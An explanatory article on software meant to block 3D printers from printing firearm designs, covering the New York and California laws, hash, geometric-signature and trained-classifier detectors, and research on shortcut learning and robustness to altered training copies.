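# Detectors trained on altered copies of banned designs: incidental features, false positives and evasion

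## Banned designs and the detectors asked to stop them

A 3D printer follows a digital file to build an object from thin layers of material, usually melted plastic. People share these files online, and some describe guns or gun parts. A detector for banned designs is software that checks a file before printing starts and refuses the job if the file appears to describe a prohibited object. Other industries use similar software to screen chatbot prompts, orders for synthetic DNA, and email attachments that may contain malware.

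Printed guns worry American legislators because the guns have no serial numbers and are made without background checks. Federal authorities counted about 1,600 privately made guns from crimes in 2017 and almost 27,500 in 2023, according to an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, *In California and New York, a push to take aim at guns*. The Justice Department did not say how many of them were printed. The article also cites an industry estimate of more than 3 million 3D printers worldwide, up from some 30,000 in 2012. In 2026, New York and California passed laws that could put a detector in nearly every new printer sold in those states.

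### From model file to machine instructions

A printed object begins as a model file. The usual format, STL (short for stereolithography), describes the object's surface as a mesh of small triangles and contains nothing about what the object is for. A program called a slicer cuts the model into flat layers and works out the nozzle's path through each one. It writes that path as G-code, a long list of elementary commands such as "move from here to there while pushing out plastic". In April 2026, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights nonprofit, gave the example of a plain rectangular part with a few recesses and holes that took 173,490 lines of G-code. The printer executes the lines in order and stores no model of the finished object.

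The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2047 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026), an analysis of an earlier draft of that state's bill, describes in detail two places along this route where a detector could run. It could run in the printer's firmware, the software built into the machine, and examine all incoming G-code. Alternatively, it could run in the slicer, and the printer would accept G-code from that slicer alone. The draft also allowed for a "handshake" between software and printer to accommodate open-source tools.

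A shape is easier to recognise in the slicer, which has the whole model, than in the printer's firmware. But a check in the slicer works only if the printer rejects files from every other slicer, and the EFF expects manufacturers to enforce that with cryptographic signatures that tie each customer to one vendor's software. Users can't avoid a firmware check by switching slicers, but the firmware has to reconstruct the shape from movement commands. *C3PO* (2018), an early database for detecting printed guns, shows that these commands contain enough information for a silhouette by drawing outline images directly from G-code coordinates. Doing this on the small processor of a printer that costs a few hundred dollars is harder, and the EFF calls it impossible for many machines. The remaining option is to upload each file to a remote server, which requires an internet connection that many printers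 lack and exposes everyone's designs to whoever runs the server.

### Two laws that wait for a finding of feasibility

New York acted first, when the governor signed a state budget containing the printer provisions on 27 May 2026, according to LegiScan's *NY S09005* (2026). The statute, which appears in the New York State Senate's *Firearm prevention technology requirements for three-dimensional printers* (2026), defines "blocking technology" as any measure that can ensure a printer will not start a job until a "firearms blueprint detection algorithm" has evaluated and cleared the file. The banned class includes whole firearms, unfinished frames and receivers, any "major component of a firearm", and parts that convert a semi-automatic weapon into a machine gun. The definition of a printer covers machines that cut material away as well as machines that add it.

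The statute requires state agencies to convene a working group of experts within 90 days. The group has a year to recommend minimum standards, and the state then has nine months to issue rules. A companion section, in the New York State Senate's *Three-dimensional printers* (2026), bans the sale of printers without blocking technology starting one year after the rules come out, with an exception for licensed gunsmiths. If the 90 days began on the day of signing and every step takes the maximum time, the ban will begin in late May 2029. The ban may never begin if the working group reports that blocking is not technologically feasible, because the state then need not issue rules until the group changes its conclusion. Before the vote, the EFF urged legislators to drop the mandate, arguing that no such technology is workable.

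One provision allows New York to build a library of gun and gun-part files, including scans of guns that police have seized, and share it with printer manufacturers and software developers who want to build or improve detectors. Anyone who trains a detector on known designs needs such a collection.

California's law is more tentative. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Assembly Bill 2047 on 26 September 2026 along with nine other gun bills. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs new bills to further prevent gun violence* (2026) lists the bills. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 2047* (2026), makes the sales ban depend on ASTM International, a private body that writes industrial standards. From July 2027 at the latest, the state's Department of Justice must check every quarter whether ASTM has published a standard for blocking technology. If it has, and the standard shows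 that blocking is technologically feasible, the department has 24 months to write its own minimum requirements, and the sales ban follows a year later. The department may stop checking if no standard exists by 1 July 2029. A standard published just before that date could delay the ban until mid-2032.

The California ban would cover firearms and machine-gun conversion devices, a narrower class than New York's, and would exempt printers that only make film props. TechRadar's *California will force 3D printer makers to block firearm printing* reports that owners of existing machines do not need to do anything.

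The latest reports gave no sign of such a standard. ASTM had nothing on the subject in August 2026, according to *California’s AB 2047 3D Printer Bill Is Weakened*, an article on the 3D printing news site Fabbaloo. *The AM Innovation and Standards Summit at Formnext 2026* (2026) describes a standards summit that ASTM held in Frankfurt on 16 November. ASTM counted 103 published standards for 3D printing and 74 in progress, and the reported discussions covered terminology, data management and the qualification of parts. CalMatters' legislative tracker page *AB 2047* (2026) shows no action on the California law after its signing.

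The earlier California draft was much more specific. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, it would have required the state to set acceptable rates for blocking harmless files and for missing banned ones, and required detectors to recognise "modified versions" of gun files already circulating on internet forums. Legislators removed these requirements during the summer. Neither state's law now sets how many harmless prints a detector may refuse or how the detector should work. Both leave those decisions to people who must first determine whether such detection is feasible.

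### Three ways to recognise a design

The simplest detector keeps a list of hashes of banned files. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's exact contents, and two different files practically never share one. The detector computes the hash of each new file and blocks the file if that hash is on the list. This takes almost no computing power and almost never stops a harmless print. But it fails if the file changes at all, whether someone alters it deliberately or just opens it and saves it again in another program. Michael Weinberg, who once oversaw trust and safety at a large 3D-printing service, argued in February 2026 that a hash list is the most logical choice for a printer's weak processor, but that its fragility makes it close to useless.

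A computed geometric signature describes a design's shape rather than its file. A programmer decides in advance which measurements will represent a shape, such as its volume or the spread of distances between random points on its surface. The detector blocks a new file if its measurements are close enough to those of a banned design. Rotating the object changes neither of these measurements, so the verdict stays the same, which engineers call invariance to rotation. The programmer has to build in each invariance through the choice of measurements, and has to decide how close a match must be for the detector to block a file. Physna, a company in Ohio, develops software of this type, and one of its managers told the Associated Press, in the Los Angeles Times report, that "Geometric search is mature". Weinberg disagrees about its use here, and groups geometry matching with hashes as something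 that a small change can defeat.

To train a classifier, a developer collects and labels examples of banned and harmless designs, and a program works out which features separate the two groups. In an early attempt to do this with guns, Li, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Image Dataset for Visual Objects Classification in 3D Printing*, turned 3D models into 61,340 flat images in ten classes, including guns, and trained a neural network that classified guns with 98.16% accuracy. Each image was 28 by 28 pixels, enough to show little more than a silhouette. *C3PO*, from the same year, worked with 22 models and put harmless objects that resemble guns, such as a gun-shaped key-chain, in a separate class. A regulator can learn very little from accuracy on a research collection about how a detector would perform on the files that people send to their printers.

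Classifiers are appealing because they might handle changes that nobody foresaw in detail. A hash can miss altered files, so a developer can make thousands of altered files and train a classifier on them. The critics object to this plan, and understanding their argument requires some vocabulary.

### How a classifier learns, and how developers score it

Suppose a developer has forty distinct banned designs, called base designs. From each, the developer generates several hundred altered copies by rotating the model, rebuilding its triangle mesh, adding slight noise to the surface and so on. All of these are positive examples, labeled "banned". A few thousand ordinary files (hooks, toys, brackets) are the negative examples, labeled "harmless".

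The classifier is a formula with many adjustable numbers that gives any file a score between 0 and 1. Training adjusts those numbers a little at a time to reduce a penalty. In a common version, the penalty is −ln *s* for a banned file with score *s* and −ln(1 − *s*) for a harmless one, where ln is the natural logarithm. The penalty for a banned file is about 0.05 if it scores 0.95 and about 0.92 if it scores 0.40, so training pushes the scores of banned files up.

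The procedure uses only the files and their labels, so the developer's knowledge of why a design is on the list never enters the formula. Gun parts have defining features, which make them work as gun parts. They may also have incidental features, which go with the label in this particular collection but are unrelated to why the design was banned. If all forty base designs came from one forum whose members export their files with the same program, some trace of that program could be an incidental feature. When a trained classifier relies on such a feature, researchers call it a shortcut. A shortcut that separates the two groups reduces the penalty as much as a defining feature would.

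The developer tests the classifier on held-out data, which are examples kept aside during training. Suppose the held-out set has three banned files, which score 0.95, 0.80 and 0.40, and four harmless files, which score 0.70, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10. The detector blocks any file that scores above a set threshold. At a threshold of 0.75, it blocks two of the banned files and none of the harmless ones. At 0.35, it blocks all three banned files but also the harmless file that scored 0.70. Blocking a harmless file is a false positive, and because this happens to one of the four harmless files, the false-positive rate is 25%. No threshold sorts all seven files correctly, because the harmless file at 0.70 scores higher than the banned file at 0.40.

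AUC ("area under the curve") is the chance that a randomly chosen banned file scores above a randomly chosen harmless one, so it doesn't depend on a threshold. This example has 3 × 4 = 12 such pairs, and the classifier orders 11 of them correctly, so the AUC is 11/12, or about 0.92. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.0.

A high AUC does not show which feature the classifier used to rank the files. If the held-out files came from the same forum and export program as the training files, a classifier that relies on traces left by that program will still rank them well. Only a test on files from other sources can show whether the score drops.

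### The argument in four premises

The case against a trained detector can now be put in order.

1. Developers will build the training set from the known banned designs plus a large number of altered copies.
2. The classifier will settle on some small incidental feature that the banned examples happen to share.
3. The detector will block harmless objects that have this feature.
4. People who want to print the banned designs will work out what the feature is and remove it, the developers will have to retrain, and the contest will start over.

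An anonymous commenter on a web forum set out this whole chain in a few sentences, during a discussion of official efforts to enlist the printing industry against machine-gun converters. The comment came with no evidence. It deserves testing anyway, because it proposes a mechanism, and a mechanism can be checked. (It also says nothing about the harmless examples, without which there is no classifier to train. What those examples contain turns out to matter a great deal.)

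Better-known critics have published parts of this argument. Weinberg argues that any attempt to identify gun parts will miss many of them and may flag unrelated parts, and that people will find ways to change a design so that it no longer matches a list. The EFF predicts that the check will catch film props, toys and decorative models, that skilled users will work out how to evade it and share the result, and that manufacturers will have to keep updating both the algorithm and its database. These are versions of premises 3 and 4, but neither critic asserts premise 2.

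The false positives Weinberg describes come from parts that look alike, not from shortcuts. A switch for a gun's safety, he writes, looks a lot like a switch for a door. If so, a classifier that relied only on the part's working geometry would still confuse the two. A detector that blocks a harmless bracket therefore doesn't confirm the commenter's account, because the bracket may share an incidental feature with the banned designs or may simply have the same functional shape as a gun part. More varied training data could fix the shortcut but not the resemblance, since the file doesn't contain the information needed to tell the two parts apart. Weinberg's point about evasion concerns hashes and geometry matching, and a trained classifier might do better or worse.

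How serious premise 4 would be also depends on premise 2. If the classifier relies on an incidental feature, an evader can remove that feature without affecting how the part works, whereas evading a classifier that relies on a defining feature means changing what makes the part worth printing.

### What supporters answer

Supporters of the laws say that the necessary technology exists, and that it need not be perfect to be worth having.

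Supporters of mandatory blocking can point to companies like Physna as evidence that the technology exists. The statement that geometric search is mature comes from a firm that would profit from a mandate, which is some reason to test the claim but not to dismiss it. The statement also concerns signatures that engineers design, so it leaves open whether a classifier trained on altered copies would work well. In June 2026, twenty prosecutors sent a letter asking three large printer companies, Bambu Lab, Creality and Flashforge, to add blocking voluntarily (Prosecutors Against Gun Violence, *20 Prosecutors from Across the U.S. Pen Letter to Major Companies*, 2026).

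The other claim is that detectors can help by adding friction. Amanda Barros Farrar, in *"Blueprint Blocking" is New York's New Battleground Against Ghost Guns*, describes this as a bet that most would-be makers of ghost guns may give up when the printer blocks the job, since laws have often changed behaviour by taking away the easy option. California's earlier draft reflected the same view and, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, explicitly barred the state from requiring a detector that misses nothing or a control that nobody can get around. Some supporters ask for more. Everytown Research's *Printing Violence*, from the gun-safety organisation that sponsored the California bill, calls for regulation that makes printing a gun "impossible", though no one on either side of the technical debate seems to expect that. The Association of 3D Printing supports both laws, even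 though its chairman, Bill Decker, told the Associated Press that "it's not going to work".

Friction is a serious reply to premise 4, because a lock that a determined burglar can pick still keeps out many people. But a design, unlike lock-picking skill, can be copied perfectly. The EFF expects that once one skilled person publishes a version that passes the check, anyone who can print a gun today will be able to print that version. How much friction remains then depends on how quickly such versions spread and how quickly the detector starts catching them. Neither side gives figures for these speeds.

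The friction argument also supports trained classifiers less strongly than it supports blocking in general. If the aim is to stop a casual user who downloads a well-known file and prints it, a list of hashes would stop the exact file, and a geometric signature would stop a copy that someone had only rotated or saved again. A classifier helps only with the files that both methods miss, and that benefit has to be weighed against any harmless prints it blocks.

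## What altered copies teach a classifier

The first premise is that developers will build a large training set by making many altered copies of the known banned designs. Three academic projects on gun detection have done this, each starting with between 22 and 30 models and making hundreds or thousands of versions of every one.

Developers make altered copies in the hope that the detector will recognise a design however someone has changed it. The forum commenter expected the detector to rely on a quirk anyway. Both can be right, because copying changes the value of some features but not others.

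### The chamfer that no copy changes

A developer might have files for three banned designs, A, B and C. In each file, the part stands upright and has a chamfer, a small bevel along an outer edge. The chamfer doesn't affect how the part works; perhaps one person drew all three designs and prefers beveled edges. The developer also has 600 files of harmless parts. None of these parts has the chamfer, and equal numbers rest on each of their six sides, so 100 stand upright.

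In this collection, an upright part is a good clue that a file is banned, since the part stands upright in all three banned files but in only one in six harmless files. The developer then makes 600 copies of each banned design, rebuilding the mesh for every copy and resting the part on each of its six sides in 100 of them. The table shows how many files have each property.

| Property | Design A (600 copies) | Design B (600 copies) | Design C (600 copies) | Harmless files (600) |
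|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stands upright | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Has the chamfer | 600 | 600 | 600 | 0 |
| Has the working geometry | 600 | 600 | 600 | 0 |

Orientation is now useless as a clue, because one file in six is upright in every column. A classifier trained on these files will probably give the same verdict whichever way up the part is, as the developer wanted. The chamfer is still as good a clue as it was before, and so is the working geometry, which is the defining feature.

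The training penalty from the previous section leads to the same conclusion. A formula that used only the chamfer could score every banned file 0.99 and every harmless one 0.01, for an average penalty of about 0.01, and so could a formula that used only the working geometry. A formula that used only orientation could do no better than score every file 0.75, the share of banned files in the set, for an average penalty of about 0.56. Even if the developer made ten thousand copies of each design instead of 600, the chamfer and working-geometry formulas would still tie at about 0.01.

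An alteration makes a feature useless to the classifier only if it varies that feature. Rotation varies orientation, and re-meshing varies the arrangement of triangles. Neither changes the chamfer, so neither teaches the classifier that the chamfer is irrelevant. Which of the two surviving features the classifier uses depends on other factors, such as how easily it can extract each one from the file.

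A developer who suspected the chamfer could make copies without it or add it to some of the hooks and toys. This works only for features that somebody has thought of. Alterations can also go too far. If the developer adds so much surface noise that some copies would no longer fit the gun, but still labels them "banned", the classifier learns that fit doesn't matter. Training a classifier to ignore a property is useful only when that property is irrelevant to the ban, and somebody who understands the part has to make that judgement.

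### Thousands of files, a few dozen designs

If half of all designs, banned or harmless, have a particular trait, the chance that three unrelated banned designs all have it is one in eight. A shape has many traits, so three designs will almost certainly share several by accident. With 28 unrelated designs, the chance that all of them have a given trait falls to about one in 270 million. Adding copies of the same designs doesn't remove these coincidences, because the copies repeat them.

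This depends on the designs being unrelated, but people who share gun files online adapt each other's work. A design adapted from another inherits its quirks along with its function, so twenty-eight files could amount to five or six independent designs.

A standard survey-statistics formula for clustered samples gives a rough estimate of how much altered copies add to a training set. If *N* files fall into groups of *m* copies, the effective number of independent examples is *N* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ). For a given feature, ρ runs from 0, when copies of one design are no more alike than files from different designs, to 1, when they are identical. A set of 9,200 files made from 28 designs has about 329 copies of each. If the copies are randomly turned, ρ is 0 for orientation and all 9,200 files count as independent examples. For a chamfer that no copy varies, ρ is 1 and the effective number is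 28. Even a ρ of 0.1 reduces it to about 270. The formula wasn't designed for neural networks, but it shows why one number can't describe the size of such a training set, since the same files provide many independent examples of orientation but very few of what banned designs have in common.

Altered copies can also add a new clue. In the table, the harmless files already lay on all six sides. Suppose they had all stood upright, and the developer had turned only the banned ones. Five in six banned files would then lie on another side, and no harmless file would, so "not upright" would become evidence of a gun part. Surface noise and re-meshing carry the same risk, because if only the banned files go through the alteration program, a classifier can tell them from the harmless ones by recognising traces of the program.

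Such a detector would score very well on held-out data made in the same way. In use, it might miss an unaltered banned design and block a harmless coat hook that somebody had just re-meshed. The developer can fix this with little extra work by running the harmless files through the same alterations at the same rates.

### The 2018 gun images

Li and colleagues, at Syracuse University and the University at Buffalo, took 30 models from Thingiverse, a site for sharing printable designs, and sorted them into ten classes. Pistols, revolvers, "special revolvers" and gun parts counted as guns. The other six classes were toy guns, gun-like objects, a video game prop, cups, horses and a Father's Day gift. The researchers loaded each model into a slicer, turned it in 15-degree steps about each axis, generated G-code for each position and projected the result onto three planes to get flat images. They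 then picked out the recognisable images by hand, dropped those that were mostly blank, and rotated, flipped and mirrored the rest.

This produced the 61,340 images, or about 2,045 for each model. The researchers trained a small network on 51,840 of them and tested it on the other 9,500. (They also give the training count as 51,480, which doesn't match the total.) The reported accuracy of 98.16% means the network misclassified about 175 test images.

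Li and colleagues treated the guns and the other objects alike, so their processing left no special mark on the guns. But they do not state that the test images came from models the network had never seen, and the follow-up project suggests that the images did not. For *C3PO*, an overlapping group of researchers used 22 models in 216 orientations each, added mirrored and quarter-turned versions, and drew training and test images at random from each class in a ratio of five to one. With this split, a view 15 degrees away from any test image has a five-in-six chance of being in the training set, and every view has several such neighbours. The network therefore had to recognise a familiar object from a slightly different angle, which it did 92.1% of the time from one view and 93.6% from three.

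A printer would need this ability because users can lay a part on the print bed in any orientation. But it doesn't show whether the network would recognise a pistol by a different designer or clear an unfamiliar toy. With about three models per class, the network could succeed by memorising each model's outline, including accidental bumps.

Two other choices make it hard to apply the figures to a working printer. The first dataset's pistol class includes a Beretta prop gun, so the label depends on how an object looks, not whether it can fire. For the single-view images in *C3PO*, crowd workers voted for the most recognisable of three projections. The proposed detector would examine all three and stop the print if any looked like a weapon, so it would routinely face the kind of view that its developers had discarded. *C3PO* describes a robust system as still a tough task and sets out plans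 to add more models, especially firearms.

### The Columbia benchmark

The strongest evidence that altered copies can support a working detector comes from a much newer paper, *An Adversarial Benchmark for Firearm Detection in 3D Printing*, by Columbia University's Geometry and the City Lab. It covers only machine-gun conversion devices for Glock pistols. The lab collected 28 of them and keeps the collection private. The lab assumes that the detector runs in the slicer, which it calls the easiest place to intervene.

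The lab then wrote programs that alter the files as an evader might. Some turn and move the device, add slight noise to its surface, rebuild its mesh or reorder the data inside the file, and one adds faulty geometry that might crash a poorly written checker. The resulting dataset had about 9,200 banned shapes and 4,400 harmless ones, which came from scans of everyday objects and mechanical parts. The lab set aside roughly 4,000 banned and 1,000 harmless shapes for testing and ran four detectors on them.

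| Detector | What it compares | AUC | Time per file |
|---|---|---|---|
| File hash | Exact contents of the file | 0.50 | 1 ms |
| Geometric signature | How the surface would vibrate | 1.0000 | 107 ms |
| Image network | Pictures of the object from many angles | 0.9989 | 119 ms |
| Point-cloud network | Points sampled from the surface | 0.9938 | 46 ms |

The hash list did no better than guessing, as expected on altered files. For the geometric signature, the program computes the frequencies at which the surface of each connected piece of a model would vibrate and compares them with those of each known device. These frequencies depend on the surface's shape, not on its position or mesh. The other two detectors are neural networks of standard, rather old types, so they are the ones relevant to the forum commenter's argument.

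The signature raised no false alarms on the 1,000 harmless shapes and missed two of the roughly 4,000 devices. Its unrounded AUC of 0.99999809 means that, out of about four million pairs of one device and one harmless shape, it ranked about eight in the wrong order. The image network ranked about 4,400 pairs wrongly and the point-cloud network about 25,000. The lab doesn't publish counts of false alarms or missed devices for the networks, and we can't calculate them from the AUC. A single harmless shape that scored above every device would produce 4,000 wrong pairs, so the image network's wrong pairs might come mostly from one odd file or from small errors spread over many.

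No single kind of alteration reduced the accuracy of any of these three detectors below about 99%. The lab did all the training and testing on one laptop and concludes that "The technology is there."

The scope of that conclusion depends on how the lab divided its files between training and testing, which it doesn't explain. If it drew the test shapes at random, each of the 28 devices would have contributed about 186 copies to training and 143 to testing. Two of its statements suggest that it did. It warns that a novel design, absent from the catalogue, will go undetected, yet it reports that the signature, which compares shapes with the catalogue, missed only two test shapes in 4,000. Both statements can be true only if nearly every test shape was a copy of a catalogued device or very close to one. The benchmark is therefore good evidence that these methods recognise known devices after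 the listed alterations, but it provides no evidence about differently shaped devices outside those 28.

The lab acknowledges this limit. It describes new designs as the most likely form of real-world evasion and says that catching them would require methods that determine whether a shape could function as a conversion device.

The lab also doesn't say outright whether the harmless files went through the same alterations. It gives both totals as the result of "applying all of the adversaries' modifications", which suggests that they did. If only the devices were altered, part of the two networks' scores could have come from detecting surface noise or faulty geometry. This is much less likely to affect the signature, which isn't trained to separate the two groups. Its near-perfect score shows that shape alone is enough to tell these particular files apart, but not that the networks relied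 on shape.

According to the lab, an object's vibration signature stays the same when someone rescales it. But a conversion device works only if it is the right size to fit a particular pistol. A desk ornament of the same shape, five times too large for any gun, would still match the catalogue. A test set of household scans and machine parts is unlikely to include such an ornament.

The lab also wants fewer than one false alarm in 10,000 harmless files and fewer than one miss in 1,000 devices before anyone deploys a detector, and it estimates that guaranteeing those rates would take datasets 10 to 100 times larger. Two misses in 4,000 already meets the target for misses on this sample, but 1,000 harmless files are too few to check the target for false alarms. The lab says it has the data and lacks only computing power. If the extra shapes are more copies of the same 28 devices, the larger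 datasets will only give a more precise measure of how well the detectors handle copies of those devices.

The methods may behave differently on other regulated parts, though the lab sees no reason why they should. A conversion device may be easier to detect just because it has an unusual shape. A part that looks like ordinary hardware, such as Weinberg's safety switch, could be much harder to distinguish.

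On altered copies of known designs, the networks were slightly less accurate than a signature that uses no learned classifier and whose invariances come from mathematics. This complicates the argument about trained classifiers. The point-cloud network was more than twice as fast, which might matter on a weak processor, but the signature missed almost nothing, so the networks had little room to improve on it.

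### Kinds of change missing from the training set

Training a classifier on altered copies could still be worthwhile if robustness to some alterations carried over to others. This matters a good deal because a developer can't list every change that a file might undergo.

In an influential early study, *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) trained networks to sort photographs into 16 categories such as dog, car and chair. Each network was trained on photographs with one kind of damage, such as blur, low contrast or noise, and beat human observers by a wide margin on that kind. The training helped little with other kinds of damage, on which the networks sometimes did slightly better than one trained on clean photographs and sometimes worse. For example, salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, looks to people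 much like uniform noise, which shifts every pixel by a random amount, but a network trained on one performed close to chance on the other.

Training on more varied conditions didn't solve this problem. The researchers trained a network on eight conditions at once, leaving out one type of noise, and it reached high accuracy on all eight. On the omitted noise, it scored between 11% and 14%. Guessing would give 6.25%, and a network trained on that noise scored above 70%.

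Training methods have improved since then, but the pattern persists in a weaker form. In *REDACT*, Kirdwichai, Driskell-Poole and colleagues (2026) studied simulated four-legged robots that use a depth camera to cross gaps, hurdles and steps. They trained the same network separately on each of four kinds of camera fault and tested every version on all four. The table gives the percentage of runs the robot completed when the faults were at their most severe.

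| Training images | Stray pixels | Gaussian noise | Missing patches | Hanging vine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean only | 9.3 | 37.3 | 4.4 | 38.1 |
| With stray pixels | 87.0 | 84.0 | 13.4 | 46.9 |
| With Gaussian noise | 66.3 | 86.3 | 17.3 | 41.4 |
| With missing patches | 35.6 | 72.1 | 69.2 | 41.3 |
| With a hanging vine | 1.9 | 25.3 | 3.5 | 83.0 |

Averaged over the four faults, robots trained on the fault being tested completed 81% of their runs, compared with 37% for robots trained on a different fault and 22% for a robot trained on clean images. Training on one fault therefore helped with others, but much less than training on the fault itself, and the benefit was uneven. Stray pixels and Gaussian noise both disturb depth values all over the image, and training on either helped greatly with the other. Training with a vine across the view made the robot worse in every condition except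 that one.

For printed parts, the closest evidence comes from networks that classify 3D shapes as clouds of points, as one of the Columbia detectors does. *Do We Still Need Rotation-Invariant Architectures?* (2026) compares ten such networks with and without extra training for invariance, on a separate benchmark with 15 kinds of corruption. Almost all the benefit came on two kinds that leave part of the surface missing. Accuracy rose by an average of 13.4 percentage points on simulated laser-scanner (lidar) data and 10.5 on occlusion, where something hides part of the object. The paper concludes that the training improved accuracy on a corruption only if it resembled one used in training and the network had room to improve. Accuracy on rotated shapes did not improve, even though the training included rotation, because the networks already handled it fairly well. A network with rotation invariance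 built into its design did best on rotated shapes, at 90.0% against 88.5% for the best ordinary network with the extra training.

Other work is more encouraging for developers. *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025) compares several popular recipes for altering training photographs, then tests the resulting networks on corruptions, deliberate attacks and pictures in unfamiliar styles. Every recipe that produced at least some images close to the original beat plain training overall, but the one that repainted every image in a new style, and so produced none, gave no benefit. Siedel, Regmi and colleagues nonetheless got good results from restyling when they combined it with computer-generated pictures and random stock edits in *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025). Their networks correctly classified 93.54%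 of corrupted images on a ten-category benchmark and 74.9% on a hundred-category one. The restyling did not combine well with every set of stock edits, however.

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the discouraging experiments mostly train on one or a few specific kinds of damage, while the encouraging ones use broad mixtures. Training on a broad mixture helps on average but doesn't guarantee robustness to any particular change, and *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) lists over-fitting to particular corruptions as a known hazard of this kind of training. Average performance is also the wrong measure for a detector facing deliberate evasion, because an evader needs only one change that works.

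A network's design can matter more than the choice of alterations. Kirdwichai and colleagues built a second network with a deeper image-processing stage, trained it with parts of its internal picture masked, and added a filter that discards regions inconsistent with the rest. Although it was trained on no damaged images, it completed 74% of runs across the four faults, twice the rate of the ordinary network on a fault it had not been trained on. When the researchers restored the ordinary image-processing stage, success with stray pixels fell from 91.2% to 32.2%.

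The Columbia scores seem to correspond to the cells of the robot table where training and test match, since the lab describes applying a single set of alterations before dividing the files into training and test sets. It reports no result for a network tested on a kind of alteration that was left out of its training. The lab could run that experiment on its existing files by leaving out each kind in turn.

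## Why training favours the easiest feature

In the invented collection of three designs, a classifier could reach the same low penalty using either the chamfer or the working geometry. Premise 2 is that training will lead it to use the chamfer, or something equally incidental. The penalty can't explain this, so the cause must be something else about the way networks learn.

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish two properties of a feature in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*. Its predictivity is how reliably it indicates the label in the training data, and its availability is how easily a model can extract it from the input. In the invented collection, both the chamfer and the working geometry have a predictivity of 100%. Their availability could differ a good deal, because the chamfer appears on one edge while the working geometry may depend on how several surfaces fit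 together. The main reason to take the forum commenter seriously is simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to fit their data with simple functions even where a more complex one would fit just as well.

### Two clues that work equally well

Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) report the closest experiment to the chamfer case in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* They trained networks on simple drawings in which colour, size, shape and orientation each predicted the label perfectly. One class might contain only small red triangles and another only large blue squares. They then tested the networks on mixed combinations, such as a small blue square, where the class a network chose showed which property it had used.

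The networks nearly always favoured colour. The researchers trained three quite different types of network, ten times each from different random starting points, and all three types relied on colour far more than on any other property. Two of them ignored the other properties altogether, scoring no better than guessing on them. When the researchers removed colour as an option, the networks relied on size instead.

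To find out why networks favour some properties over others, researchers measured how small a network could be and still learn each one. A network needed about 1,200 adjustable numbers to learn colour, 4,600 for size and 17,600 for shape. Orientation needed more than 273,000, the most they tried. The networks used the properties in nearly the same order. The pattern was weaker on photographs of faces. There the networks relied most on ethnicity, then on gender and age, but none of the three accounted for their perfect scores on ordinary test images, so they had probably found another clue that nobody had labelled. A developer who lists every incidental feature he can think of could likewise miss one.

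The training penalty helps to explain why a slower feature doesn't catch up later. In a standard classifier, a banned file changes the adjustable numbers in proportion to 1 − *s*, where *s* is the file's current score. This factor is 0.5 for a file that scores 0.5. Once an easy feature has raised the score to 0.99, the factor is 0.01, or 50 times smaller, so the network learns much less about the harder feature from that file.

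Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024), in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, prove something similar for small networks that start with weights close to zero. Early in training, some units line up with a few directions in the data and grow, while the rest stay negligible. These directions depend on the data, not on the number of units, so a wider network doesn't learn a wider range of features at this stage.

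They also tested a full-sized network on "dominoes", images with a handwritten digit in one half and a photograph in the other. In training, each digit always came with the same kind of photograph, such as a 1 with a car. On new images with the pairing broken, the digit could be identified from the network's features about 99% of the time. A simple classifier fitted to the same features named the photograph's subject at most about 45% of the time, whereas a network trained on the photographs alone reached around 90%. Longer training didn't help, and in one version it lowered the score by about eight percentage points.

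An earlier domino experiment by Shah and colleagues (2020) had a more extreme result, according to *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026). It had only two classes, a 0 with a car and a 1 with a truck, and replacing the vehicle did not change the network's classification. Larger networks, ensembles and several standard training remedies did not change this result.

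### When the easier clue is the worse one

In a real collection of gun files, an incidental feature would rarely separate banned designs from harmless files perfectly. A few designs would lack it and some harmless files would have it, so the working geometry would be the better guide. Hermann and colleagues tested a case of this kind and found that a model may still learn to rely on the less reliable feature.

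The researchers invented data with two underlying features. The "core" feature matched the label 90% of the time, and the "shortcut" feature matched it less often. Each feature was a single number, which they spread across an input of 100 numbers. To make the shortcut more available, they multiplied it by a constant so that it accounted for more of the variation in the input, without changing how well it predicted the label. They trained the networks on 3,200 examples.

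Some use of the shortcut is sensible because two imperfect clues are better than one. In the experiment, the shortcut matched the label 85% of the time and the correlation between the features was 0.6. Under those conditions, the best possible classifier gives the core feature about two and a half times as much weight as the shortcut. The researchers therefore measured how far each network departed from the best classifier. They tested the network on 900 points that covered every combination of the two features, including many where the two disagreed, and compared how closely its outputs matched each feature. The difference between the two is the network's reliance on the shortcut. Subtracting the best classifier's reliance gives the shortcut bias, which runs from −1 to 1 and is zero for a network that uses the two features in the right proportion.

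One network mostly followed a shortcut that was right 85% of the time, less often than the core feature, but was amplified 64 times more. Its bias towards the shortcut was 0.53, and deeper networks had a larger bias on the same data.

The bias also depended on the type of network. Hermann and colleagues found little of it in linear networks, which compute a weighted sum of their inputs. Most modern networks add a simple nonlinear step, called an activation function, between one layer of sums and the next. The most common is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. A single hidden layer with ReLU was enough to produce the bias.

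The researchers derived the same contrast mathematically for very wide two-layer networks, with some approximations. If *a* is a feature's amplification and *μ* measures how far apart it puts the two classes, a linear network is equally sensitive to both features whatever their amplifications. A ReLU network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product *a* × *μ*. The values of *μ* for features that are right 90% and 85% of the time are about 1.28 and 1.04. In this idealised setting, a ReLU network is therefore more sensitive to the less accurate feature once that feature's amplification is more than about 1.24 times the other's. The result gives only the direction of the bias, and an effect at 1.24 might be too small to notice in practice.

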